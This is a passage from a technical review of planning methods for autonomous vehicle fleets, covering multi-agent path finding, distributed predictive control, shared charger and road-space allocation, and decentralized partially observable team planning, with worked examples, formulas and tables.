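Cost is another obstacle. In *Replacing the Stop Sign*, VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone (2008) note that the roadside equipment is expensive and propose a version with no manager, intended for junctions that now have stop signs.

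### Multi-agent path finding

A reservation manager deals with one junction and one request at a time. Multi-agent path finding plans complete routes for all the cars together, which suits a depot, a car park or a warehouse with many robots. The planner starts with a graph, which is a set of places and the links between them. Each car has a starting place and a goal, and in each time step it either moves along a link to a neighbouring place or waits. If *p*ᵢ(*t*) is the place of car *i* at step *t*, two cars are in conflict when they are at the same place or swap places:

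$$p_i(t)=p_j(t)\qquad\text{or}\qquad p_i(t)=p_j(t+1)\ \text{and}\ p_i(t+1)=p_j(t)$$

The planner must find conflict-free paths for all the cars. Usually it also minimises either the sum of the arrival times or the time of the last arrival, and sometimes it cannot do both. *Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Graphs* (Yu and LaValle, 2015) gives an example with three robots on a loop, which must all travel the same way round. If the long side of the loop is 20 steps, clockwise travel gives arrival times that add up to 43, with the last robot arriving at step 21. Anticlockwise travel cuts the sum to 32, but the last robot arrives at step 24. A taxi operator would face the same choice between minimising the average wait and minimising the longest wait.

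The most direct method is to treat all the cars as one vehicle and search through its possible moves. On a square grid, each car has five options per step, since it can move in one of four directions or wait. With 20 cars, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations for the first step alone.

### Conflict-based search on two cars

*Conflict-based search for optimal multi-agent pathfinding* (Sharon, Stern and colleagues, 2015) avoids most of these combinations by planning each car's path separately and dealing with conflicts only where they occur. The algorithm keeps a tree of partial solutions. Each node has a list of constraints, such as "car A must not be at place D at step 2", and a shortest path for each car that obeys that car's constraints.

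Suppose cars A and B approach a crossing D on different roads. Each needs three steps to reach its goal, and each would be on D at step 2. The algorithm builds this tree:

| Node | Constraint | Path of car A | Path of car B | Sum of arrival times | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | None | A0, A1, D, A2 | B0, B1, D, B2 | 6 | Both at D at step 2 |
| Left child | A not at D at step 2 | A0, A1, A1, D, A2 | Unchanged | 7 | None |
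| Right child | B not at D at step 2 | Unchanged | B0, B1, B1, D, B2 | 7 | None |

The algorithm plans the root's paths without considering conflicts, so their total of 6 is a lower bound for any collision-free plan. It finds the conflict at D and creates two children, one for each car that could give way. In each child it replans only the car with the new constraint, which waits for one step. It then takes the node with the lowest total, finds no conflict in its paths, and returns them as the plan, with a total of 7.

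The algorithm has to keep both children because it can't determine in advance which car should give way. If a third car were close behind B and turned off just before D, delaying B would delay that car too, and the left child would cause less total delay. The algorithm discards a child if its constraints leave a car with no path, as *Pairwise Symmetry Reasoning for Multi-Agent Path Finding Search (2021)* describes.

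The first conflict-free plan that the algorithm takes from the tree is optimal. Splitting a node never loses a valid plan, because in any valid plan at least one of the two cars is absent from D at step 2. Adding a constraint can never make a path shorter, so every plan further down the tree is at least as long as the one above it. The algorithm takes the shortest plan first, so if that plan has no conflict, no unexplored part of the tree can contain a shorter one. Conflict-based search is also complete for solvable problems, meaning that it will find a solution given enough time.

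Planning time depends more on the number of conflicts than on the number of cars. A hundred cars whose shortest paths never meet need only a hundred separate searches. But each conflict can double the number of branches, so 20 conflicts could produce about a million branches and 30 about a billion. Later versions reduce this growth. *An Analysis of Constraint-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Algorithms* (2025) divides them into those that change the constraints and those that change the search, and some of the latter accept a plan slightly worse than the best. *The Cost of Classical Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Combrink, Roselli and Fabian, 2026) reports that algorithms can now find optimal plans for the low hundreds of agents and good but not optimal plans for thousands.

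### Why the best plan is hard to compute

Yu and LaValle proved that finding an optimal plan is NP-hard, whether the planner minimises total arrival time, last arrival time, total distance or the longest distance any one robot travels. No known method solves an NP-hard problem in time that grows only as a polynomial in the problem's size, such as its square or cube, and none exists if P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe.

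Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a traffic problem. The puzzle asks whether a set of variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is satisfied. Each condition offers three ways to satisfy it. For each variable, the traffic problem has an upper and a lower road side by side, and one robot that must drive along one of them. Its choice of road stands for "true" or "false". For each condition, another robot must drive in the opposite direction along one of three of these roads. Every robot can reach its goal without waiting only if each condition's robot has a road with no oncoming traffic, which is possible exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast planner would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

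Yu and LaValle conclude that the difficulty comes from robots that share paths in opposite directions. Yu (2015), in *Intractability of Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Planar Graphs*, shows that the problem stays hard on planar graphs, which are maps where no link passes over another. Besides better algorithms, he suggests layouts with highways and elevated junctions that keep opposing streams apart. Ordinary roads with a lane for each direction already largely separate opposing traffic, so a city street is probably easier to plan for than a narrow car park.

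Finding any collision-free plan, however long the cars take to complete it, can be much easier than finding the best one. If every link in the graph works both ways, a plan can be found in polynomial time. Zhang, Kamiyama and Yoshiwatari (2026) summarise the known results for one-way links in *PSPACE-Completeness of Multi-Agent Path Finding for Large Agents*. With one-way links, the problem is NP-complete in general, but it can be solved in polynomial time if every place can be reached from every other, as is normal in a street network.

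These easy cases treat cars as points. A real car can scrape another that is parked beside the link it drives along. Agafonov and Yakovlev (2025), in *Multi-Agent Path Finding For Large Agents Is Intractable*, proved that finding any plan at all is NP-hard once agents have a physical size. Zhang and colleagues then showed that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the agents are discs and only one moves at a time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and most computer scientists believe they are harder than NP-complete problems.

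### What the grid leaves out

The standard form of path finding, with equal time steps and moves of equal length, also suits cars poorly. Combrink and colleagues calculate that a plan on a square grid is sure to be collision-free only if each agent fits in a disc whose radius is at most about 0.35 times the distance between neighbouring places. A car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide needs a disc of radius 2.4 m, so the places would have to be almost 7 m apart, about twice the width of a traffic lane.

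Combrink and colleagues measured how much these simplifications lengthen trips. They compared the best standard plans with more realistic plans in continuous time, where agents can start moving at any moment and move diagonally. On four simulated maps, the continuous-time plans cut total travel time by an average of at least 5% where space was narrow and at least 17% where it was open. Nearly all of the gain came from diagonal moves, which the standard form can't represent because each takes about 1.41 time steps. Making the grid twice as fine recovered less than 3%. For traffic in lanes, the loss is probably closer to the 5% figure, since cars there have few chances to move diagonally.

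A car that can't turn on the spot needs a further calculation to convert grid moves into a path it can drive. The no-collision guarantee then depends on that calculation too.

### Planning one car at a time

Prioritised planning is much faster than conflict-based search. The planner puts the cars in order and finds the shortest path for the first. It records the places and times on that path as taken, plans the second car's path around them, and continues down the list. Each car needs only one search, so computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of cars, although later searches have more reservations to avoid. If every search succeeds, the paths have no conflicts. But a search can fail even when a solution exists, because the planner never revises an earlier car's path.

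Consider a single-lane corridor with places 1 to 5 in a row and a passing bay beside place 2. Car A has to go from 1 to 5, and car B from 5 to 1. If the planner starts with A, it sends A straight through, so A is at place 2 after one step and at place 3 after two. B can't reach the bay in time and has nowhere else to go, so planning fails. If the planner starts with B, A can use the bay:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
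|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car B (planned first) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Car A (planned second) | 1 | 2 | Bay | Bay | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Trying every order does not always help. If the bay is beside place 3, in the middle, both orders fail because whichever car is planned first drives past the bay before the other can enter it. The problem can be solved if A waits at place 1 for one step, which gives B just enough time to enter the bay. The cars then arrive after 5 and 6 steps. Prioritised planning misses this solution because the first car never waits for a car later in the order. Conflict-based search finds it because it can add a constraint that keeps A away from place 3 at step 2.

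Sharon and colleagues describe the same weakness in HCA*, a well-known form of prioritised planning. HCA* can deadlock when there are many agents, and its plans may be far from optimal.

### Choosing the order at a junction

Li, Hoang and colleagues, in *Intersection Coordination with Priority-Based Search for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that first come, first served is a form of prioritised planning that ranks cars by their earliest possible entry time. They replace this fixed order with priority-based search, which builds a tree much like that of conflict-based search. But each branch gives one car priority over another for the whole crossing, instead of banning one car from one place at one moment. This settles every conflict between the two cars, so the tree is much smaller.

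Priority-based search can generally fail in the same way as prioritised planning, but Li and colleagues prove that their version always finds a plan at a junction. This is because a low-priority car can wait in its lane until every higher-priority car has left, and then cross alone. The corridor has no such place to wait. They assume that cars can leave the junction once they have crossed, so the proof would not cover a queue that blocks the exit.

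The same reasoning limits the computing time. Along any branch, the algorithm settles each pair of cars at most once, and 20 cars make 190 pairs. The total time is polynomial in the number of cars, but the exponent in the worst-case bound can be large. If a path crosses other paths at *d* points, the bound grows as the number of cars to the power *d* + 3, which is the thirteenth power for ten crossing points.

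In Li and colleagues' experiments, the method ran much faster than this bound suggests. It was also far faster than an exact optimiser, and its plans were only slightly worse. It took slightly more computing time than first come, first served, but produced much better plans. It does not guarantee the best plan, partly because it stops at the first plan it finds. This seems a good compromise for a busy junction, where the plan must be ready before the cars arrive.

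### Distributed model predictive control

All the methods so far can run on one computer that knows everyone's position. In distributed model predictive control, each car has its own computer and plans only a few seconds ahead. It repeats the following cycle, typically several times a second:

1. The car measures its own position and speed, and collects the latest plans from its neighbours.
2. It computes the sequence of accelerations and steering angles that best serves its trip over a short horizon of *N* steps while keeping clear of the neighbours' planned positions.
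3. It sends its new plan to the neighbours.
4. It carries out only the first step of the plan, then starts again with new measurements.

In its simplest form, the problem that car *i* solves in the second step is:

$$\min_{u_i}\ \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\ell_i\big(x_i(k),u_i(k)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \big\|p_i(k)-\hat p_j(k)\big\|\ \ge\ d\ \ \text{for each neighbour } j$$

Here *x* is the car's state, *u* is its control input (acceleration and steering), and ℓ is the penalty for a step, for instance for the time and energy it uses. *p*ᵢ is the car's own planned position, *p̂*ⱼ is its neighbour's predicted position, and *d* is the smallest distance allowed between them. The car's limits on speed, braking and steering are further constraints.

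Each car considers only its neighbours, so its computing time depends on how many cars are nearby and hardly at all on fleet size. A central computer planning for 100 cars would have to consider 4,950 pairs of cars.

Engineers want to guarantee recursive feasibility, which means that if a car has a safe plan now and follows it, it will have a safe plan at the next step too. For a single car, the usual proof builds a safe plan for the next cycle from the current one, by dropping the step the car has just carried out and adding a safe step at the end, such as staying stopped. The optimiser then only has to find a plan at least as good as this one.

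With several cars, this argument works only if the neighbouring cars also follow the plans they announced, but they are all replanning at the same time. Suppose cars A and B approach a merge and each has announced that it will give way. Each calculates that its best response is to go, so both announce that they will go. Both then calculate that they should give way, and the cycle repeats. If they reach the merge while both plan to go, both enter, although neither car broke a constraint in its own calculation.

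One remedy is prioritised planning over a short horizon, in which the cars plan in turn, each around the finished plans of those before it. The last car in a long chain must then wait for all the others. Another remedy is to limit how far a car may depart from its announced plan. *Distributed Model Predictive Control Using a Chain of Tubes (2016)* treats the neighbours' influence as a disturbance of limited size and keeps each vehicle inside a "tube", a band around its planned path. It proves recursive feasibility, but notes that the controller may then work only from a small range of starting conditions. On a road, wide tubes would mean large gaps between cars.

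The proof in *Distributed Model Predicted Control of Multi-agent Systems with Applications to Multi-vehicle Cooperation (2020)* requires that every car start with a feasible plan and that the cars' initial assumptions about where they will be at the end of the horizon be nearly right. Because the permitted error is hard to calculate in practice, the paper suggests finding it by trial and error. *Network-Realised Model Predictive Control Part II (2025)* adds a first layer of control that weakens the effect of neighbours on one another, so that engineers can tune each predictive controller almost separately.

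Recursive feasibility is harder to prove when planning involves choices with only two options, such as whether to change lanes. *Cooperative Trajectory Control for Synchronizing the Movement (2022)*, which presents a controller for two connected cars separated by other traffic, notes that the standard proof generally fails for such choices. It instead proves recursive feasibility using special features of its constraints.

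### Delayed messages

When messages are delayed, a car plans around outdated positions. If a car ahead was travelling at 15 m/s when it sent its plan and then braked hard, it will stop 1.5 m short of its expected position for every tenth of a second that the message is late. With a delay of one second, the error is 15 m. The following car therefore has to allow for the longest possible delay in its safety margin, much as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety allows for a response time.

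*A Robust Distributed Model Predictive Control Framework for Consensus of Multi-Agent Systems (2022)* deals with message delays that vary. Its proof takes an earlier plan, drops the steps that have passed and fills the end with zeros. A 20-step plan that is three steps old still has 17 useful steps, but a delay close to the length of the horizon would leave almost none. The guarantee therefore holds only when the maximum delay, the length of the horizon and the strength of the controller's corrections together satisfy certain conditions. If a message arrives later than the assumed maximum, the proof no longer applies.

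That theorem concerns vehicles that must agree on a common state while respecting limits on their inputs, which is different from avoiding collisions. Recursive feasibility applies only to the constraints in the optimisation. If those constraints do not include a minimum distance between cars, the optimisation can remain feasible at every step and still allow a crash.

### Tests on model cars

The evidence for these planning methods comes mainly from proofs and simulations. Combrink and colleagues' 2026 comparison also used simulated maps. Full-size tests are expensive because they need several equipped vehicles at once. *Networked and Autonomous Model-scale Vehicles for Experiments in Research and Education (2020)* gives this expense as a reason for using model cars, which are between simulation and full-size tests in realism and cost.

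*Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab (2020)* describes one such test site, where 18 model cars drove round a track together, each following a short-horizon plan. The lab can add any number of simulated cars to its 20 physical ones. Its experiments show that the planning software can run on moving vehicles. But the cars get their positions from the lab's own system, and its software makes them all apply their new plans at the same moment. Cars on a road would have neither advantage, and without them old messages and conflicting plans become dangerous. *Small-Scale Testbeds for Connected and Automated Vehicles and Robot Swarms (2025)* surveys such sites and sets out a roadmap for them.

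## How are limits on chargers, road space and staff shared across a fleet?

Many of a fleet's limits can be planned for in less detail than collision avoidance, which requires knowing exactly where each car will be. A site with 20 chargers can serve any 20 cars, so planning a car's charging there only requires knowing how many others will be there. The same goes for a stretch of road or a team of technicians. De Nijs (2019), in *Resource-constrained Multi-agent Markov Decision Processes*, calls agents that share only such limits weakly coupled, and plans for up to a thousand of them at once.

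*Constrained Multiagent Markov Decision Processes* (De Nijs, Walraven and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes instantaneous limits from budgets. An instantaneous limit applies separately at each moment. For example, a charger or a lane of road is free again once a car leaves it, and a remote operator who can help only one car at a time is free again once that car no longer needs help (a later section covers remote assistance in practice). A budget, such as a month's allowance of technicians' hours, is used up over time, so the planner must also track what is left.

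### The joint problem as a linear programme

It is hard to decide which cars get a charger without also deciding what the cars should do. The value of an hour's charging depends on the trips the car would make afterwards, and the best trips depend on when it can charge. In *Optimal Resource Allocation and Policy Formulation in Loosely-Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, Dolgov and Durfee combined both decisions into one optimisation problem.

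De Nijs writes a version of this problem as a linear programme, extending the one for a single agent in the first section. Let *x*ᵢ(*t*, *s*, *a*) be the probability that car *i* is in state *s* at time *t* and takes action *a*. A state might be a zone of the city and a battery level. The planner solves:

$$\max_{x\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,t,s,a}x_i(t,s,a)\,r_i(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i,s,a}x_i(t,s,a)\,c_i(s,a)\ \le\ L_t\ \ \text{for every } t$$

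Here *r* is the reward, *c* is the amount of the resource an action uses (1 for plugging in, 0 otherwise) and *L* is the number of chargers. Each car's probabilities must also fit together over time, so that the chance of being in a state equals the total chance of arriving there:

$$\sum_{a}x_i(t+1,s',a)=\sum_{s,a}P_i(s'\mid s,a)\,x_i(t,s,a)$$

Suppose 100 cars each have 200 possible states and three actions, and the plan covers 24 hours in hourly steps. The programme has 1.44 million unknowns, which is large but manageable. A planner that treated the fleet as one vehicle would have to consider 200¹⁰⁰ joint states.

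This saving depends on limiting only the average use of the chargers and on assuming that cars affect one another only through that shared limit. If one car's action directly changes what happens to another, as at a merge, the programme no longer describes the problem, and the prices described below can fail too, as a later section explains. Cars in a real fleet affect one another both directly and through shared limits. In 2021, de Nijs and colleagues wrote that combining resource planning with other methods of coordination was almost completely unexplored.

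### Allocating in advance

The safest way to share the chargers is to reserve them. The planner adds a yes-or-no variable for each car and hour, and a car may plan to plug in only in hours when its variable is "yes". If at most 20 variables are "yes" in any hour, demand can't exceed 20 chargers, whatever happens on the road. The cars also don't need to communicate during the day. But with yes-or-no variables, the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of cars and hours.

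De Nijs therefore proposes a faster method that builds up the reservations one at a time:

1. Compute each car's best plan if it has no reservations.
2. For every reservation that would allow a car to do something new, compute how much that car's expected reward would rise.
3. Grant the reservation with the largest gain, and replan that car.
4. Repeat until no more reservations fit, then swap reservations between pairs of cars wherever this raises the total.

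The method runs in polynomial time, but it can miss the best allocation.

### A price per unit

The planner can put a price on charger use instead of reserving chargers. Each hour has its own price λ, a Lagrange multiplier like the one in the first section, and each car separately finds the plan that maximises its reward minus what it would pay. The planner adds up the cars' expected use in each hour and adjusts the prices, and the cars plan again.

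Each round is fast because all the cars can plan at the same time, but prices alone may not produce a usable plan. Suppose 100 identical cars can charge at a central site with 20 chargers or at a distant depot with plenty of room. Charging is worth 8 to each car at the central site but only 5 at the depot, because the cars must drive there empty. As with the fixed penalty at the merge, no single price for the central site gives the right mix. Below 3, all 100 cars choose the central site; above 3, none do; and at exactly 3, the two options are equally good.

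One remedy, which de Nijs attributes to Agrawal, Varakantham and Yeoh, is to assign the chargers greedily. The planner gives chargers to the cars in descending order of the value of their plans until the chargers run out. Each remaining car uses its best plan that needs no charger.

### Column generation

Column generation uses prices to find good plans and a linear programme to mix them. Yost and Washburn applied it to constrained decision processes in 2000. Each possible plan for a car is a column in the programme, and there are far too many to list, so the algorithm generates only those that could improve the result:

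1. Each car finds its best plan at the current prices and reports the plan's expected reward and its expected use of chargers in each hour.
2. The master problem, a small linear programme, gives a weight to every plan proposed so far. The weights for each car add up to 1, and the total expected use must stay within the limits.
3. Solving the master problem also gives new prices. Each price is the amount by which the fleet's total reward would rise if there were one more charger in that hour.
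4. The cars plan again at the new prices. The algorithm stops when the prices no longer change.

Suppose every car in the example starts with only the depot plan. The central chargers are then unused, so their price is zero and every car proposes the central site. The master problem mixes the plans so that an average of 20 cars use the central site, for a total reward of 560. One more charger would let another car gain 3, so the new price is 3. At this price both plans are worth 5 to a car, no car can propose anything better, and the algorithm stops.

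Each car picks one plan at random before it sets off, using its weights as probabilities, and follows that plan throughout. Like the full linear programme, this gives an optimal result when the limit has to hold only on average. De Nijs expects column generation to be much faster in practice, because the cars plan in parallel and each solves an ordinary planning problem.

### Twenty chargers and 100 cars

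The master problem in the example has more than one optimal solution. In one, 20 fixed cars go to the central site and the other 80 go to the depot. In another, every car has a one-in-five chance of going to the central site. Both solutions score the same because average demand at the central site is 20 in each. But if all 100 cars draw independently, demand exceeds 20 about 44% of the time.

An operator can't always avoid this by picking particular cars, because whether a car needs to charge depends on the trips it happened to get. If each car plugs in independently with probability *p*, the chance of overload is:

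$$\Pr(X>20)=\sum_{k=21}^{100}\binom{100}{k}p^k(1-p)^{100-k}$$

To bring this just below 1%, *p* has to fall from 0.2 to 0.1235, which cuts average demand by 38%, from 20 cars to about 12.4. Actual charging falls slightly less, by a third, because at the higher rate an average of 1.6 cars find every charger taken. If those cars leave, the average number of chargers in use falls from 18.4 to 12.3.

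In practice the planner needs a rule that works when cars have different plans and this formula does not apply. *Bounding the Probability of Resource Constraint Violations in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2017) derives one from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sum of independent quantities can stray from its average. The planner replaces the true limit *L* with a lower one, *L*\*, and then solves the average-limit problem as before:

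$$L^*=L-\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\ln(1/\alpha)\,\textstyle\sum_i c_{\max,i}^2}$$

α is the permitted chance of overload, and *c*max is the most a car can use at once. With 20 chargers, 100 cars and α at 1%, the reduced limit is 4.8 chargers. It is this low because the bound must hold for any pattern of independent use, including cars that plug in half the time, whose total use varies most.

The table compares the options. In the first row, 20 of the cars each have a reserved charger but need it only a fifth of the time.

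| Rule | Average chargers in use | Chance that demand exceeds 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One reserved charger for each of 20 cars | 4.0 | 0 |
| Hoeffding limit for 1% | 4.8 | Under 1 in 10 million |
| Exact limit for 1% | 12.3 | Just under 1% |
| Average limit only | 18.4 | 44% |

To recover some of the lost capacity, de Nijs starts from the Hoeffding limit and relaxes it. After each round of planning, a simulation estimates how often overload occurs, and the planner raises the limit until that rate reaches the permitted level. In this example the limit would rise from 4.8 to about 12.4. De Nijs and colleagues point out that this gives up the strict guarantee, because the overload rate is only an estimate. The method also suits a tolerance of 1% much better than one in a million, which would take an enormous number of simulated days to check.

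A larger fleet can use a larger share of its chargers. With 1,000 cars and 200 chargers, average demand can be about 172 before the chance of overload reaches 1%, so the operator gives up 14% of capacity, compared with 38% for the smaller fleet. But these figures assume that cars charge independently, and cold weather drains all their batteries faster. Suppose half the evenings are cold, and the probability that a car needs a charger is 0.167 on those evenings and 0.08 on mild ones, so the average is still 0.1235. Demand in the smaller fleet then exceeds its 20 chargers on about 15% of cold evenings and about 8% of all evenings. An operator should therefore test a limit on data from its busiest days.

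### Experiments with the planning methods

De Nijs tested the methods in simulation on problems with the same structure as a fleet's, though none involved road vehicles. In one, household heaters shared a limited power supply. In another, planetary rovers shared equipment as they moved around a grid.

The greedy reservation method produced plans nearly as good as the exact method's, in a fraction of the time, on problems small enough for both. In a harder test, with heaters planned over 24 steps, the exact method exceeded a one-hour limit with only four heaters. The greedy method took a few seconds even on the largest problems.

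De Nijs ran 500,000 simulations of the average-limit plans and recorded how often the most overloaded resource exceeded its limit. With enough rovers, relaxed limits with a 0.5% tolerance gave nearly the same reward as plain average limits, with about a hundredth as many overloads. Small teams gained little from tolerating overloads unless the tolerance was very high. This matches the charger example, where a larger fleet needs proportionally less spare capacity.

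The largest test had 1,000 simulated web users sharing one advertising budget. The full linear programme was too big to solve, but column generation took less than a second. Without a safety margin, the plan overspent the budget about half the time. Relaxed limits with tolerances of 5% and 10% made overspending much less frequent and reduced reward only slightly.

### Deciding during the day

If the cars stay in contact with a dispatcher, the dispatcher can wait to see which of them need a resource before assigning it. Suppose there is one technician for 100 cars, and each car has a 1% chance of breaking down during a shift. If the dispatcher assigns the technician to one car in advance, that car has a 1% chance of needing help. If the dispatcher waits, there is a 63% chance that at least one car breaks down and can use the technician. A plan that only has to meet the limit on average can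 let every car count on the technician, because the expected number of breakdowns is exactly one. However, two or more cars break down in 26% of shifts. De Nijs analyses the same mathematics using the example of a lottery with a single prize.

Waiting can be dangerous if the cars' plans ignore the possibility of a refusal. De Nijs proves that replanning at every step can perform arbitrarily badly when the allocation only has to meet the limit on average. In a fleet version of his example, a profitable long trip has an even chance of leaving a car's battery almost empty, and there are chargers for half the fleet. Expected demand equals the number of chargers, so the planner sends every car on the long trip. In almost half of all cases, more than half the cars return with almost empty batteries, and some are stranded however well the dispatcher then replans.

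De Nijs's solution is an arbiter, a program that checks the cars' intended actions at each step and changes some of them if the total would exceed a limit. Beforehand, the cars simulate the whole fleet many times to estimate how often the arbiter would overrule each action, and they plan using those estimates. A car that expects frequent refusals would come back with more charge left. De Nijs and colleagues report good results on the heating problem, but they note that the method does not guarantee the quality of the plans, which can settle into a poor pattern. The arbiter also needs a working connection, so de Nijs suggests keeping advance reservations as a fallback.

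### Road space and other uncertain limits

A fleet usually shares the road with cars it doesn't control, so the room left for its own cars varies. Suppose a road has room for 40 fleet cars on a quiet day and 10 on a busy one, with each equally likely. A planner that uses the average would send 25 cars every day, which is 15 too many on busy days and 15 too few on quiet ones.

De Nijs instead adds the current limit to every car's state, so that each plan can differ between quiet and busy days. The linear programme then has a separate constraint for each possible level of the limit. In his tests, this gave better rewards and fewer overloads than planning for the average, but took more computing time. The method helped even when the agents could communicate and replan every three steps.

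A fixed limit is only a rough model of a road, because traffic slows gradually as cars are added. De Nijs and colleagues treat this as a separate class of problem, congested systems, in which the penalty rises with use and there is no sharp limit. Each car's travel time depends on how many others chose the same road, so the cars are no longer independent.

### Dispatching electric robotaxis

*Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (Afèche, Benjaafar and Zhao, 2026) applies a similar linear programme to an electric robotaxi fleet. Its unknowns are flows of cars, such as how many empty cars with a given battery level leave one zone for another each hour. The programme maximises profit, and the total car-hours spent on all activities each hour can't exceed the number of cars in the fleet.

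The best plan provably gives each zone a battery threshold, and a car whose charge is above it never goes back to the depot to recharge. The threshold is higher where the depot is close or passengers are few. Cars with little charge should also avoid moving to places where extra charge is especially valuable, such as busy zones far from the depot.

The case study uses 2025 ride-hailing records from Manhattan, with 7,000 cars, 64 zones and one depot in Queens. A car can work for up to six hours between charges, and each depot visit takes an hour. In the Monday afternoon and evening peak, the fleet could serve 69.6% of demand. Taking battery levels into account raised peak profit by at least 10.5% over a policy that recharges cars only when they reach the minimum level and otherwise ignores their charge. Outside the peak, the gain was at least 30.1%. Simple rules with a few fixed thresholds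 achieved 83% of the peak gain, so an operator may not need the full optimisation.

With no limit on chargers, about 1,000 cars, or one in seven, charged at once, roughly as expected for cars that work for six hours and then charge for one. When Afèche and colleagues capped the number of chargers below 13% of the fleet, the best plan no longer recalled any car early, because cars that had run down to the minimum filled every charger. Some cars also stood unused because they could not be charged. In the model, a shortage of chargers puts a price on each place at the depot, which lowers the thresholds.

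Because the model works with steady flows, its cap on chargers limits average use. This is less of a problem for such a large fleet than in the 20-charger example. If the 7,000 cars charged independently, about 1,070 chargers, only 7% more than the average demand, would keep the chance of overload below 1%. A real fleet is likely to need more chargers, since many cars will run low at the same time after a busy period.

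Jacobsen, Kulcsár and Lindman (2025), in *Combined Stochastic and Robust Optimization for Electric Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand*, plan for a fleet that uses public chargers, which other drivers may be occupying. A neural network forecasts passenger demand and free chargers, and the planner builds a tree of possible futures from the forecasts. It chooses trips, empty moves and charging times that do well on average across the tree, carries out the first step and plans again. It plans for the worst case in energy use and travel times, which makes sense because a flat battery takes a car out of service and is therefore a more serious problem than a late pick-up.

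In simulations of San Francisco and Chicago based on real taxi data, the planner cut median passenger waits by up to 36% and the distance driven to reposition empty cars by 27% compared with simpler planners. Energy-efficient cars maintained steady service even with small batteries, while less efficient ones needed larger batteries and more charging infrastructure.

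## What changes when each car sees only part of the scene?

Most of the planning methods described so far assume that the planner has every car's position and surroundings. On the road, a car relies mainly on its own sensors. Suppose cars A and B approach a pedestrian crossing from opposite directions, and a parked van hides one kerb from B. Only A can see whether someone there is about to step out, and B has to decide what to do before it can see whether A slows down.

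Suppose a pedestrian steps out at one approach in ten, and only A can see them. Slowing down delays B by three seconds. If B always slows, it loses three seconds every time, usually unnecessarily. If it never slows, it passes a pedestrian at full speed at one approach in ten. With A's view, B could slow only when necessary and lose an average of 0.3 seconds per approach.

### The team model

Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*, define a model for such teams, the cooperative multi-agent constrained partially observable Markov decision process. It extends the constrained Markov decision process from the first section by specifying who observes what. Each time step goes as follows:

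1. Every car receives the same common observation, and each car also receives a private observation of its own.
2. Each car chooses an action based on the common history (all common observations so far) and its private history (its own private observations and past actions).
3. The team incurs one objective cost, which it tries to minimise, and several constraint costs, which it must keep within limits. All of them depend on the state and on every car's action.
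4. The state changes, as in any Markov decision process.

At the crossing, the common observation might be whether the road is wet. A's private observation is whether a pedestrian is about to step out, and B's is whether a lorry is close behind B. The objective cost is the total delay. One constraint cost counts passing a pedestrian at speed, and another counts braking hard in front of the lorry.

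As in the first section, the limits apply to expected discounted totals, and the cars follow a product policy. Without the constraints, the problem is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which researchers have studied for much longer than the constrained version.

### How the search grows

A car that sees the whole state can choose its action from that state alone, but a car with a partial view also needs its history, because a pedestrian who walked behind the van a moment ago is probably still there. A single car can condense its history into a belief, a probability for each possible state. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, explain that a team can't do the same because updating a joint belief requires every car's observations and actions, and no car has them all. If each car instead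 tries to model the other, car A has to estimate what car B believes, including what B believes about A, and so on without end.

The planner therefore has to choose an action for every sequence of observations a car might receive. If the policy is deterministic, a car can work out its own past actions from its observations, so only the observations matter. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) gives the number of deterministic policies for one agent with |*A*| actions, |*O*| possible observations and *h* steps:

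$$|A|^{\,(|O|^h-1)/(|O|-1)}$$

With two possible observations, a car has one situation to plan for at the first step, then 2, 4, 8 and 16 at the next four. That is 31 situations over five steps, and with three possible actions in each, the car has 3³¹ policies.

| Steps | Situations per car | Policies for one car | Policies for a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4.8 million |
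| 4 | 15 | 14 million | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 31 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10²⁹ |

A computer that checked a billion pairs of policies per second would need about 12 trillion years for the last row. The two observations and three actions come from a standard toy problem, in which two agents stand before two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. Each agent can listen or open either door, and each hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. A real car has far more possible observations. Five steps is also a very short horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 459 steps account for 99% of the total weight.

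Oliehoek and colleagues describe a faster method than checking every pair of policies. The planner fixes B's policy and finds the best one for A, then fixes A's and improves B's, and repeats until changing either policy alone brings no improvement. This method can settle on a poor plan. Suppose two cars meet at a narrow bridge, and letting A go first takes 10 seconds while letting B go first takes 6. If the planner starts with A going first, changing only one car's policy makes both go or both wait, so it never finds the faster plan.

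Large fleets may have many interchangeable cars. Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, count how many agents follow each policy without tracking which ones. For 12 agents with eight policies each, this reduces 69 billion joint policies to 50,388. An earlier method that counted actions and observations made the number of policies explode. With the new method, the computation needed to evaluate joint policies grows only polynomially with the number of agents, provided the agents fall into a few groups. The method could suit idle taxis in the same zone, but cars on different arms of a junction aren't interchangeable. The number of policies per car still grows with the number of steps, as in the table.

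### Why no fast general method exists

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the team problem with a finite number of steps is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, even without constraints. NEXP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Here the question is whether any joint policy earns at least a given reward, and the proposed solution is a joint policy. "Complete" means every problem in NEXP can be translated into this one in polynomial time.

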